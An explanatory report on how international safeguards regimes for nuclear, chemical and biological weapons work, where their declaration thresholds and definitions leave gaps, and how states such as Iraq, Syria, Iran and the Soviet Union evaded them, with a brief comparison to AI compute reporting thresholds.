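# Verification gaps and threshold evasion under international safeguards regimes

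## How treaty safeguards work and how a state can evade them from inside

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting, inspection and monitoring that an international body uses to check that states do not divert declared nuclear items to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies them, mostly under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970. Several states have worked towards nuclear weapons while they were parties to the treaty and admitted inspectors. They used verification gaps, which are places that the rules or instruments did not reach. Threshold evasion is a narrower practice in which an actor keeps an activity below the level at which it must be reported or runs a serious chance of detection. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons raise the same problem in other forms.

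### The bargain

The NPT has two classes of party. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are nuclear-weapon states because each had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All others join as non-nuclear-weapon states and promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. In exchange, they keep what Article IV calls an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, with access to the equipment and materials it needs. The nuclear-weapon states promise not to pass on weapons or help anyone else make them, and all parties undertake to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. To check that non-nuclear-weapon states keep their promise, Article III requires each of them to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) describes as covering all nuclear material in all the state's peaceful nuclear activities.

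The idea of nuclear safeguards predates the NPT. In a November 1945 declaration, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for safeguards "by way of inspection and other means", but conceded that no system of safeguards would by itself stop a nation bent on aggression. According to *The IAEA’s Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty’s Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020), governments could not agree on an international control body in 1946, so countries that exported reactors and uranium sent their own inspectors to their customers. The IAEA, founded in 1957 to both promote and control nuclear energy, gradually took over those inspections. Its early safeguards covered only particular supplied items, such as one reactor and its fuel. India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the NPT, still have agreements of that kind, and Nuclear Engineering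 International reported that the IAEA's conclusion about them for 2024 covered only the items under safeguards.

A government that accepts inspectors mainly gains assurance about its neighbours. Before the NPT, many states were considering nuclear weapons or at least the ability to make them, and the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, argues that without verification many would have kept that option open "just in case". Inspection is also supposed to deter violations, because a violator risks being caught early and then facing enforcement. Both effects depend on whether governments believe that the IAEA would detect a violation.

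### Declaration, inspection, conclusion

The state first sends the IAEA a report of its nuclear material and design information about its plants, then regular accounts of what has come in, gone out or changed form. Inspectors visit the plants and compare the operator's records with those accounts. They count items, measure material, take samples, and check the seals and cameras left on earlier visits. For each plant, an agreed document called the facility attachment sets how often inspectors come and which parts of the site they may enter routinely. Analysts in Vienna then compare the results with satellite images, scientific publications and information from other governments. The IAEA reports that in 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

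Under a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA looks for diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. It therefore has to judge whether a state's declaration is both correct and complete. Completeness is much harder to judge, so for a state with only a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA's annual conclusion is at most that *declared* material stayed in peaceful use. If the state has also accepted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places, the IAEA can draw the "broader conclusion" that *all* nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. According to an EU statement to the IAEA's Board of Governors, 75 states had a broader conclusion and another 63 were still being evaluated.

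The narrower conclusion can be accurate even when a state has a known violation. In 2011 the IAEA's Board found that Syria had built a reactor without declaring it. *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), published by the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes in its review of past cases that the IAEA's statement for 2018 still recorded that all declared nuclear material in Syria remained in peaceful uses.

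When the records and the observations disagree, the state first gets a chance to explain. If the discrepancy involves enough material, or if the state restricts access, the matter goes to the Director General, who may report it to the Board. The 35 governments on the Board decide whether the state has failed to comply with its safeguards agreement, not whether it has broken the NPT itself. The Board can call for a remedy, suspend technical assistance, ask for equipment back and report the state to the United Nations Security Council. The IAEA cannot physically stop a diversion, so UNIDIR treats the report to the Security Council as the agency's main tool.

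### What inspectors count, and in what amounts

A nuclear explosive needs fissile material, in practice highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent of the isotope uranium-235. Enrichment raises that share, and the IAEA classes uranium as highly enriched at 20 percent or more. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. It forms in uranium fuel inside a running reactor, and a reprocessing plant can separate it from the spent fuel. Civilian industry uses the same processes, so the presence of a plant does little to show whether its purpose is military, and inspectors track the material instead.

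Their unit of concern is the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of nuclear material at which inspectors can no longer rule out that a state could make one explosive device from it. The IAEA sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium. For uranium below 20 percent, which would need further enrichment before anyone could use it in a weapon, the figure is 75 kilograms of contained uranium-235. The word "contained" matters to the arithmetic:

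- At 90 percent enrichment, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 is about 28 kilograms of uranium.
- At 20 percent it is 125 kilograms of uranium.
- In reactor fuel enriched to 4 percent, 75 kilograms of uranium-235 is 1,875 kilograms of uranium.

These figures allow for losses in processing and are not critical masses, the minimum amounts that can sustain a chain reaction.

Inspectors use the significant quantity to decide how much work to do at a given plant. They aim to do enough to conclude that nobody has diverted one significant quantity or more over an accounting period, and that no abrupt removal of that size has happened during the year. A state must still declare smaller amounts, such as four kilograms of plutonium.

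The IAEA needs some number of this sort because checking everything would cost too much. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, estimates that cutting the plutonium figure from 8 to 4 kilograms, the value the United States Department of Energy uses, would require inspections about twice as often. The IAEA could hardly afford that. The Belfer Center once put the agency's annual safeguards budget at a little over 3 percent of New York City's police spending, a comparison that is some years old but gives the order of magnitude.

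Concerns about intrusion also limit inspections. Inspectors visit commercial plants, and the standard agreement requires the IAEA to protect the industrial secrets they see there. Governments also guard their sovereignty. Russia and some others have objected to the IAEA designing inspections around each state as a whole, partly because they fear that its staff would judge them subjectively or rely on forged information. A threshold gives inspectors and governments a firmer standard, but it also means that inspectors don't aim to detect misuse below a certain amount. Moore accepts that if this amount is enough for a weapon, there is an arguable "hole" in the system.

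Legislators have also begun to set reporting thresholds for artificial intelligence. These laws require a developer to report once its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (counted in FLOP) used to train a model, passes a fixed number. A developer below that number owes no report under the rule, whereas a state must declare its plutonium even if it has less than the significant quantity of eight kilograms.

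### Routes that need no withdrawal

A state that wants a nuclear weapon can leave the NPT, as North Korea announced in 2003 that it was doing. But withdrawal is public and alerts every other government, and a state can make much of its progress toward a weapon while still in the treaty.

One way a state can evade safeguards is to divert nuclear material it has declared. Under a comprehensive agreement, diversion means removing nuclear material from peaceful activities for weapons "or for purposes unknown", so the IAEA does not have to prove what the state meant to do with it. The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state removes a significant quantity in a single action, from protracted diversion, in which it removes small amounts that add up to that much over an accounting period. Safeguards work best against diversion because inspectors have records to check and know where to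 go. But the Belfer Center warns that a state that holds separated plutonium or runs enrichment centrifuges could move enough material for a weapon so fast that timely detection would be very difficult, if not impossible.

A state can instead build a separate programme and declare none of it. Inspectors then have no records to check and no agreed list of locations to visit. Until 1991 the IAEA concentrated on declared material because it believed that any secret programme would be linked to the declared one and would show up there. Iraq's secret programme had no obvious links, and routine inspections missed it. Governments drew up the Additional Protocol in the 1990s largely in response to this failure. Finding a hidden plant usually takes intelligence capabilities that the IAEA lacks, so it depends on what governments choose to share.

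The remaining route is to advance lawfully. A state declares its enrichment or reprocessing plants, admits inspectors, and accumulates material and skill until it is a short step from a weapon. Specialists call this nuclear latency. Israel had it in mind when it bombed the Syrian reactor in 2007 rather than report the building to the IAEA. According to the Belfer Center, one worry was "safeguarded proliferation", in which Syria would have operated the reactor under inspection while building the capacity to break out later. The inspection system is not designed to stop this. If the declarations are complete and the material matches the records, inspectors have no violation to report.

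Iran's stock of enriched uranium illustrates how close a declared programme can come to a weapons capability. The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’* reports an IAEA figure of 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 percent. If all of it were at 60 percent, it would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. The NPT sets no ceiling on enrichment. Iran is only a partial example, however, because it also failed to declare nuclear activities, and the IAEA Board has acted against it for that.

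### The cases that reached the Board

Up to 2020 the Director General had reported eight states to the Board for breaches of comprehensive safeguards agreements. The table follows UNIDIR's review.

| State | First report to the Board | How the breach came to light | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | July 1991 | Outside information; inspections ordered by the Security Council after the Gulf War | Non-compliance; reported to the Security Council for action |
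| North Korea | February 1993 | IAEA inspections of its first declaration | Non-compliance; reported for action |
| Iran | March 2003 | Public reports of undeclared facilities | Non-compliance; reported for action in February 2006 |
| Syria | June 2008 | Information about the building that Israel had bombed | Non-compliance; reported for action in June 2011 |
| Romania | June 1992 | Romania's own report | Reported for information only |
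| Libya | February 2004 | Libya's own disclosure | Reported for information only |
| South Korea | September 2004 | South Korea's own disclosure | Serious concern; not reported |
| Egypt | September 2004 | IAEA review of the information Egypt had supplied | Serious concern; not reported |

These labels do not divide cases cleanly. The Board's resolution on Libya used the word "non-compliance", but it sent the case for information only, because Libya was already cooperating. The Director General wrote of "a matter of concern" in Egypt's case, without the word "serious". The Board evidently considers a state's conduct after discovery as well as the breach itself.

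A finding of non-compliance can have mild consequences, as it did for Romania. In May 1992 the new Romanian government reported that its predecessor had carried out small-scale reprocessing in 1985 without declaring the material or the facility. It asked the IAEA for a special inspection, which goes beyond routine visits. The Board recorded the former regime's non-compliance and had the Director General inform the Security Council. Romania remains the only one of the eight cases in which the IAEA successfully used a special inspection.

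According to UNIDIR, every case in the table except North Korea's concerned undeclared material in the early stages of the fuel cycle, and North Korea also diverted material for weapons. The IAEA's standard procedures exposed only two of the eight cases, North Korea and Egypt. Three states reported themselves, and in the other three cases the first information came from outside. Routine inspection therefore has a poor record of finding hidden work. The cases are weaker evidence about inspection of declared material, because a state that expects inspectors to catch a diversion has good reason to build elsewhere, and an undetected diversion would not appear in the table.

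None of the eight had an Additional Protocol in force when it committed the breaches. South Korea's took effect in February 2004, and the government disclosed its earlier experiments while submitting its first declaration under the protocol.

The Board found Iran non-compliant again in June 2025, over its lack of cooperation in an investigation of uranium traces at undeclared sites. In September 2026 it voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Iran's ambassador called the resolution a "political tool" and argued that war with the United States and Israel had made it impossible to inspect the bombed sites. As of mid-November, inspectors had not had access to Iran's key nuclear facilities since before the strikes of June 2025, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

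## Deciding what must be declared and what the definitions leave out

IAEA inspectors follow nuclear material because governments chose to count material, rather than equipment, plants or research, when they negotiated the model safeguards agreement in 1970 and 1971. Inspectors can weigh material, and the amounts in a state's books have to add up. But the choice also determines what a state may do without reporting it. Governments chose differently for chemical weapons, where they combined lists of substances with a ban on harmful purposes, and for biological weapons, where they relied only on purpose.

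### The point at which uranium enters the books

A mill turns uranium ore into a powder called yellowcake, which a conversion plant then purifies for reactor fuel or for enrichment. The IAEA's model agreement, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153, 1972), excludes material in mining and ore processing. Under paragraph 34(c), the full procedures begin only when uranium has "a composition and purity suitable for fuel fabrication or for being isotopically enriched" and leaves the plant or process stage that produced it. Ordinary yellowcake is not pure enough, but the paragraph gives no figure for the required purity, so someone has to judge whether a given product has reached it.

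Before that point, a state only has to tell the IAEA the quantity and composition of such material when it imports it or exports it to a non-nuclear-weapon state, along with the destination of those exports. It doesn't have to report trade for specifically non-nuclear purposes, or yellowcake that it mines, mills and stores at home. A state with its own ore can therefore hold a large stock of uranium that appears in no IAEA account. If it supplied a secret plant from that stock, the books at its declared plants would still balance.

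The drafters chose this cut-off because mines handle huge tonnages of rock containing little uranium, and the model agreement directs the IAEA to concentrate on the stages from which a state could readily make weapons. The Additional Protocol later narrowed the gap. The version for the European Union's non-nuclear-weapon states, *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria*, requires information on the location, status and capacity of uranium mines and concentration plants. It also covers stocks that have not reached the 34(c) purity, if a location holds more than ten tonnes of uranium. Neither duty involves detailed accounting, so the IAEA learns roughly what exists but does not audit it as it audits reactor fuel. It receives this information only from states that have accepted the protocol.

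### Military uses that the treaty permits

The drafters left another gap on purpose. The NPT bans nuclear explosives but not every military use of nuclear energy, and its safeguards apply only to "peaceful" activities. Paragraph 14 of the model agreement therefore lets a state withdraw uranium from safeguards while using it to fuel a submarine reactor, which is military but not an explosive.

The state must inform the IAEA and make clear that the use does not break any earlier promise to keep the material in peaceful use. It must also undertake not to make weapons from the material while safeguards do not apply. The two sides then agree on an arrangement that identifies, "to the extent possible", the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the withdrawn material, and safeguards resume when the material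 returns to peaceful use. The IAEA's consent covers only timing, procedures and reporting, and may not include approval of the military activity or access to classified knowledge of it.

Paragraph 14 does not settle where the military activity begins. It might begin when a sealed reactor goes into a hull, or much earlier, in the plant that makes the fuel. An earlier starting point would put more places and material outside normal inspection. The text also does not specify whether "the Agency" that must agree is the IAEA's staff or its Board.

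No state had completed such an arrangement by November 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA 'satisfied with the level of engagement' in first report*. Three states with different fuel plans were in talks.

- Australia is acquiring submarines under AUKUS, its 2021 pact with Britain and the United States, whose own submarines use highly enriched uranium. It plans to receive the reactors already fuelled and sealed. The European Union, in its *EU Statement on Agenda Item 11*, noted Australia's commitment not to enrich uranium, reprocess spent fuel or produce nuclear fuel. The three partners described the consultations as ongoing in the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna's *Trilateral statement delivered by Mr Mat Fox* (2026).
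- Brazil told the IAEA in December 2021 that it wanted to negotiate, according to the IAEA (2024). Its agreement has an equivalent clause, Article 13, under which the parties are working out "special procedures". Brazil told the 2026 NPT review conference that its submarine would use low-enriched uranium. Brazil has its own enrichment plants.
- South Korea held its first technical consultation on 8 October 2026. It plans to import uranium enriched to no more than 20 percent, make the fuel at home and launch its first submarine in the mid-2030s.

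Inspectors can count a sealed reactor from abroad as an item when it arrives and when it leaves. Where safeguards stop matters more when a country makes its own fuel, because the uranium passes through several plants before it reaches the submarine. However, Australia's fuel would be much closer to weapons grade.

Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, set out the critics' case in InDepthNews in November 2025, warning of a gap in safeguards and a risk of diversion. He argued that whatever Australia and Brazil obtain will set a precedent for every later applicant. He also accused the AUKUS partners of first claiming the authority to set the standard themselves, before relenting under criticism. He named South Korea among the possible applicants, and it notified the IAEA in September 2026. China's objection is more about who decides. At the Board meeting of 18 November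 2026, its ambassador, Li Song, argued that the Board and all member states should settle how the IAEA monitors South Korea's submarine fuel, as VOA reported in *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*.

The AUKUS governments responded in the British foreign ministry's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), arguing that the drafters of the NPT foresaw naval propulsion, that the treaty permits transfers at any enrichment level if the purpose is not a weapon, and that the IAEA may negotiate with a member state in confidence. They called China's repeated agenda item politically motivated and denied that anyone would bypass the Board, which will receive the Australian arrangement "for appropriate action".

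The governments have the stronger legal argument, since paragraph 14 exists for this use and sets no enrichment limit. The critics are more convincing about precedent. Australia's mission in Vienna has promised that the IAEA will still be able to confirm that no declared material has been diverted and that no undeclared activity exists. Nobody outside the talks can judge that promise until there is a text of the arrangement. The phrase "appropriate action" also leaves unclear whether the Board could reject an arrangement or only take note of it.

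### Weapons work that uses no nuclear material

Safeguards apply to nuclear material, but much of the work on a bomb, such as calculating how a device would behave or testing conventional explosives, can be done without any. Such work may violate the NPT's ban on manufacturing nuclear weapons, although lawyers disagree about how early "manufacture" begins. The model agreement does not require the state to declare this work, and inspectors have no routine right to look for it.

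The Additional Protocol requires somewhat broader declarations. The American *Draft Handbook for Sites*, written for organisations that must report under the US protocol, covers the manufacture of nuclear-related equipment, trade in specified items and some research that involves no nuclear material. The research must concern the fuel cycle, such as enrichment or reprocessing, so warhead design is still outside the declaration. When six powers negotiated limits on Iran's programme in 2015, they evidently found existing safeguards insufficient, because they added a separate section banning specific activities useful for designing a nuclear explosive, including certain computer simulations.

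### Chemical weapons: a list joined to a purpose

Toxic chemicals are harder to count because industry makes them in enormous amounts for plastics, pesticides and medicines. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, therefore combines two approaches. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the convention's inspections.

The ban itself depends on a chemical's intended purpose. Under Article II, any toxic chemical, or any chemical used to make one, counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement are all permitted purposes. This rule, known as the general purpose criterion, also covers chemicals invented after governments signed.

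Declarations and routine inspections of industry work mostly from three lists, called schedules, with amounts attached.

| Category | Examples | Yearly amount that triggers a declaration | Yearly amount that triggers routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: agents with little or no peaceful use | Sarin, VX, sulfur mustard | Over 100 grams for research, medical or pharmaceutical work; any amount for protective work | Every declared facility |
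| Schedule 2: chemicals with limited commercial use | BZ, an incapacitating agent | Over 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Over 10 kilograms, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3: chemicals with large commercial uses | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Over 30 tonnes | Over 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Much of ordinary chemical industry | Over 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Over 200 tonnes |

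These amounts apply to lawful production. A state must declare an actual chemical weapon in any quantity, listed or not.

### Novichok and the limits of a list

Soviet chemists developed the nerve agents known as Novichok from the 1970s onwards. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist from the programme, described it in the Russian press in 1992, before the convention opened for signature. Governments still left the agents off the schedules. Mirzayanov published chemical structures in a book in 2008, and even then governments were reluctant to list the agents, partly because other people could learn from a public list what to make.

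In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed all of its declared stockpile, nearly 40,000 tonnes. Less than six months later, someone used a Novichok agent against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England. Britain blames Russian operatives, and Russia denies it. The agent was not on a schedule, but the attack was still illegal because the general ban covers any toxic chemical used to harm people. The omission mattered for routine checks because a laboratory that made a few hundred grams for supposed research had no Schedule 1 declaration to file, and the quantity was far too small to count under "other organic chemicals".

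The parties agreed in November 2019 to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1, the first time they had expanded the schedules. The change took effect in June 2020, 28 years after Mirzayanov's disclosure. The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill that August, and the OPCW found a nerve agent in his samples that resembled the newly listed ones but was not on the list.

In its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* in November 2026, Britain said it was highly likely that Navalny's killers used epibatidine in 2024. Epibatidine, a toxin first found in frogs, is not on any of the convention's schedules. Britain also accused Russian forces of using riot control agents in Ukraine. The convention lets police use those chemicals but forbids them as a method of warfare, so their legality depends on who uses them and for what.

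### Chlorine and Syria's incomplete declaration

Whether chlorine counts as a chemical weapon also depends on its purpose. Cities use it to disinfect water, but a government that drops it on people is using a chemical weapon. No schedule lists chlorine, and it contains no carbon, so it does not count as an organic chemical either. A plant can therefore make any amount without declaring it to the OPCW.

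The OPCW's investigators have attributed several such attacks in the Syrian civil war to the Syrian air force. In January 2026, more than nine years after an attack on Kafr Zeita, they reported reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian military helicopter had dropped at least one pressurised cylinder there on 1 October 2016, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026). An earlier OPCW mission had found that a chlorine cylinder was used as a weapon in the attack. In 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council, the body of member governments that oversees its work, had told Syria to declare its chemical weapons, including "chlorine that is not intended for purposes not prohibited". The order needed the double negative because a requirement to declare all chlorine would have included chlorine used to treat water. Syria missed the 90-day deadline on every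 measure in the decision, and the parties suspended its voting rights in 2021.

The definitions covered the rest of Syria's arsenal, since sarin and mustard had always been on the convention's schedules. Syria joined the convention in September 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and submitted a declaration. The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities listed in it and of all the declared chemicals that left the country in 2014. But Syria, which had also hidden a reactor from the IAEA, had left much of the programme out of the declaration.

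OPCW staff found gaps when they compared Syria's declaration with documents, samples and interviews, and from 2014 onwards they raised 26 issues with the government. By May 2026 they had resolved 7. The other 19 concerned large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria may never have declared or that inspectors could not verify, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The OPCW also had information on more than 100 locations that might have been involved in the programme, beyond the 26 that Syria had declared.

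Access improved after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and OPCW teams began visiting suspected locations in March 2025. They found traces of two chemical warfare agents in buried barrels, and interviews with former weapons experts supported the OPCW's view that Syria's declaration was incomplete. In May 2026 a team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria's mission to the OPCW counted 54 bombs like those used at Ltamenah in 2017 and 25 surface-to-surface munitions like those fired at Eastern Ghouta in 2013, according to Arab 48's *Syria* (2026).

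The new government later added 42 aerial bombs to its declaration, and the OPCW verified their destruction in August, according to *OPCW praises Syria's cooperation in destroying weapons* by SANA, Syria's state news agency. That was the first verified destruction of declared Syrian chemical weapons since 2014. The OPCW restored Syria's rights in July 2026. Its new head, Sabrina Dallafior, still called finding the remaining weapons urgent when she visited Damascus, according to the Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*. Earlier in the year, Syria's army opened an investigation into 75 undeclared cylinders that had disappeared from a location near Aleppo.

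The OPCW deserves some credit for doubting the declaration for more than a decade and keeping those doubts on the record. But inspectors found the bombs only after a government that wanted them found had taken power.

### The inspection that nobody requests

Under Article IX of the convention, any party can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another party's territory, including undeclared sites, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The inspected state may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, for instance by covering equipment or limiting which rooms inspectors enter, but it must let the team in within 108 hours of its arrival in the country.

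No party to the Chemical Weapons Convention is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. Some of the reasons are political. A request amounts to a public accusation, and the accused government can respond with a request of its own. The accuser may have to reveal intelligence to support its suspicion. If inspectors then find nothing, perhaps because the site had several days to clean up, the suspect looks innocent. The Executive Council may also make a state that abuses the procedure pay for the inspection.

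Governments have also usually had less confrontational options than a challenge inspection. After Salisbury, Britain asked the OPCW to test samples on British soil rather than demand entry to Russian laboratories. In Syria, a special decision in 2013 let inspectors visit any site that a state party identified as part of the programme, so a challenge would have added little. Inspectors still did not reach the hidden weapons, because they needed good information and a cooperative host.

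It is hard to tell how much the unused power to request a challenge inspection deters states, because a state might decide against building a secret plant for that reason without anyone knowing. But each year without a request probably makes the first one seem a more serious step. This matters beyond chemical weapons, since some proposals for AI agreements also include challenge inspections.

### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

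The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, in force since 1975, defines the agents it bans only by purpose. Its parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The convention has no list of agents, declaration threshold or inspectorate. A party that suspects another can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes.

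The Soviet Union expanded its weapons programme after becoming one of the treaty's three formal custodians, along with Britain and the United States. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation whose work on vaccines and other products helped hide the programme. The programme, which also included military laboratories, came to employ tens of thousands of people. The treaty's wording made it easier to hide, because a state could lawfully grow a dangerous microbe to develop a vaccine, and no outsider had the right to check a laboratory's purpose in growing it.

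In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials doubted this, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave them no means to inspect the site. Better evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits stopped within a few years, and outsiders never gained access to Russia's main military biological laboratories.

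The Security Council route has not worked any better. In 2022, Russia became the first state to use it, accusing Ukraine and the United States of running military biological programmes in Ukraine. Only China joined Russia in voting for an investigation. Three members voted against and ten abstained.

From 1995 to 2001, governments negotiated a protocol to add verification. It would have required declarations of biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories and certain vaccine plants, and an inspectorate would have visited declared sites and investigated suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. Its negotiators argued that the measures would not catch a determined cheat, and that visits would put biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk. That December the United States tried to end the negotiating mandate, and the conference adjourned for a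 year without agreement.

The American argument about detection had some force, because the same fermenter can grow a vaccine strain or a weapon, and a plant can sterilise it between the two. But the argument sets a demanding standard, because nuclear inspectors do not reliably find hidden plants either. Supporters of the protocol expected less of it. They thought a state that had filed declarations would have to keep a false story consistent for years, across many sites and in front of visitors.

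Other governments were unwilling to continue without the United States, and formal work on verification did not resume for two decades. In December 2022 the parties set up a working group to consider compliance and verification along with other measures. They hoped it would finish by the end of 2025, but it missed that target. The group decides by consensus, so any one government can hold up a package of measures. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. The convention still has no inspectors in late 2026, and the next review conference is due by the end of 2027.

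### Lists and purposes compared

With a list of scheduled substances, inspectors can use a laboratory to determine whether a substance is on the schedule and how much of it is present. Companies can tell what they must declare, and a missing report is a clear breach. But governments must agree on every addition, and a state looking for a way around the list can read it too. Both problems applied to the Novichok agents, and the fear of publishing their structures slowed the update further.

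A ban based on purpose has no such boundary. It covered the agent in Navalny's samples and the chlorine at Kafr Zeita without any amendment. But purpose doesn't show up in a sample, and in both cases investigators could establish it only after someone had used the chemical. In the Soviet case, the decisive evidence came from insiders. A state that quietly stockpiles chemicals without using them can maintain an innocent explanation for a long time.

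The Chemical Weapons Convention combines the two approaches, which covers some of the weaknesses of each. Routine inspection covers the known agents, and the general ban keeps all others illegal, but production of unlisted agents in small amounts still escapes routine inspection. The nuclear rules also combine the two approaches, but they use purpose to exempt material rather than to extend the ban. Paragraph 34(c) relies on a physical property that inspectors can measure, while paragraph 14 lets a state remove uranium from inspection by declaring a purpose for it, even though inspectors could measure it.

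The phrase "types and quantities", in both the chemical and biological treaties, is an attempt to make purpose measurable. A government that holds tonnes of a nerve agent cannot plausibly claim that it is for medical research. The test works less well in biology, where a sample small enough to fit in a freezer can grow into a large stock within days or weeks.

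## Setting the amount: significant quantities, small holdings and enrichment limits

An amount set in a nuclear rule stays meaningful between inspections because uranium, unlike a microbe, does not multiply in storage. The IAEA plans its inspections around one such amount and excuses states from most ordinary safeguards if their holdings stay below another. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on the size of its uranium stockpile and the level of enrichment. Any government that knows these limits also knows how much it can do before the rules apply.

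### Where the eight kilograms came from

The model safeguards agreement gives the IAEA the objective of "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", but the governments that negotiated it did not define "significant" or "timely". According to physicist Thomas Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005), an advisory group of safeguards experts then spent several years quantifying the objective. The group decided it needed four numbers: the amount of material, the time allowed for detection, the probability of detecting a diversion and the probability of a false alarm.

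The four numbers constrain one another. If inspectors must detect a smaller loss with the same instruments and the same number of visits, they will either miss more real diversions or accuse more innocent operators.

In 1977 the group proposed its values as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements, and the IAEA accepted them on those terms. Nearly fifty years later, the agency still bases its planning on 8 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

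### The case for a smaller number

Cochran worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group that had made its own estimates of how much plutonium or uranium a weapon needs, depending on the size of the explosion and the skill of the designers. Based on these estimates, the group proposed cutting the IAEA's values by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1 kilogram for plutonium and 3 kilograms for highly enriched uranium. Cochran called the official values "technically erroneous and excessive".

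The IAEA's definition supports his case. A significant quantity is the approximate amount at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". If a skilled team could manage with much less than eight kilograms of plutonium, the possibility already exists at the smaller amount. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the figures allow for unavoidable losses in conversion and manufacturing, but losses could explain a factor of eight only if a state wasted seven-eighths of its material. The official figures make more sense as a rough allowance for a government building its first device without much experience, though the definition contains no such condition.

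The better reasons for keeping the number are practical. Moore estimates that halving the plutonium figure would require inspections about twice as often, which suggests that an eightfold cut would require far more frequent inspections. At plants that handle material as powder or liquid, a smaller target could also fall below what instruments can reliably measure.

The IAEA also uses the significant quantity in other parts of its planning. For each state, its analysts estimate how long every possible route to weapons material would take, and they assign more inspections to the shorter routes. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), experts from member governments helped define a model undeclared plant for these estimates, with standard times for processing one significant quantity. By June 2025 the agency had applied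 the method to 45 states. Changing the significant quantity would alter all of those estimates.

Cochran argued that a lower threshold would not solve the problem by itself, because a state with separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium could turn it into weapon components before diplomats had time to react, however carefully inspectors counted it. He therefore wanted to forbid non-nuclear-weapon states from holding a significant quantity of either material, from running enrichment plants and from reprocessing, even on a small scale. Many governments would regard this as ending their Article IV right to peaceful nuclear energy.

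He also pointed out an oddity at 20 percent enrichment, where the significant quantity drops from 75 kilograms of uranium-235 to 25. A state with 375 kilograms of uranium enriched to just under 20 percent therefore holds one significant quantity. Cochran calculated that further enrichment would turn this stock into about 80 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, or three significant quantities.

### States with almost nothing to declare

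Most countries have no reactor and no plan to build one, and full safeguards would give them a lot of paperwork for very little material. Paragraph 37 of the model agreement lets any state ask to exempt small holdings. The main limits are one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium combined, and ten tonnes of natural uranium, which is one significant quantity of that material. If the state later wants to process or store exempt material together with safeguarded material, safeguards have to resume.

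The one-kilogram limit uses a weighting. Plutonium counts in full. Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more counts as its weight multiplied by its enrichment, written as a fraction. Below 20 percent, the multiplier is five times the square of the enrichment. One counted kilogram therefore corresponds to:

- about 1.1 kilograms of uranium at 90 percent enrichment
- 5 kilograms at 20 percent
- 125 kilograms at 4 percent.

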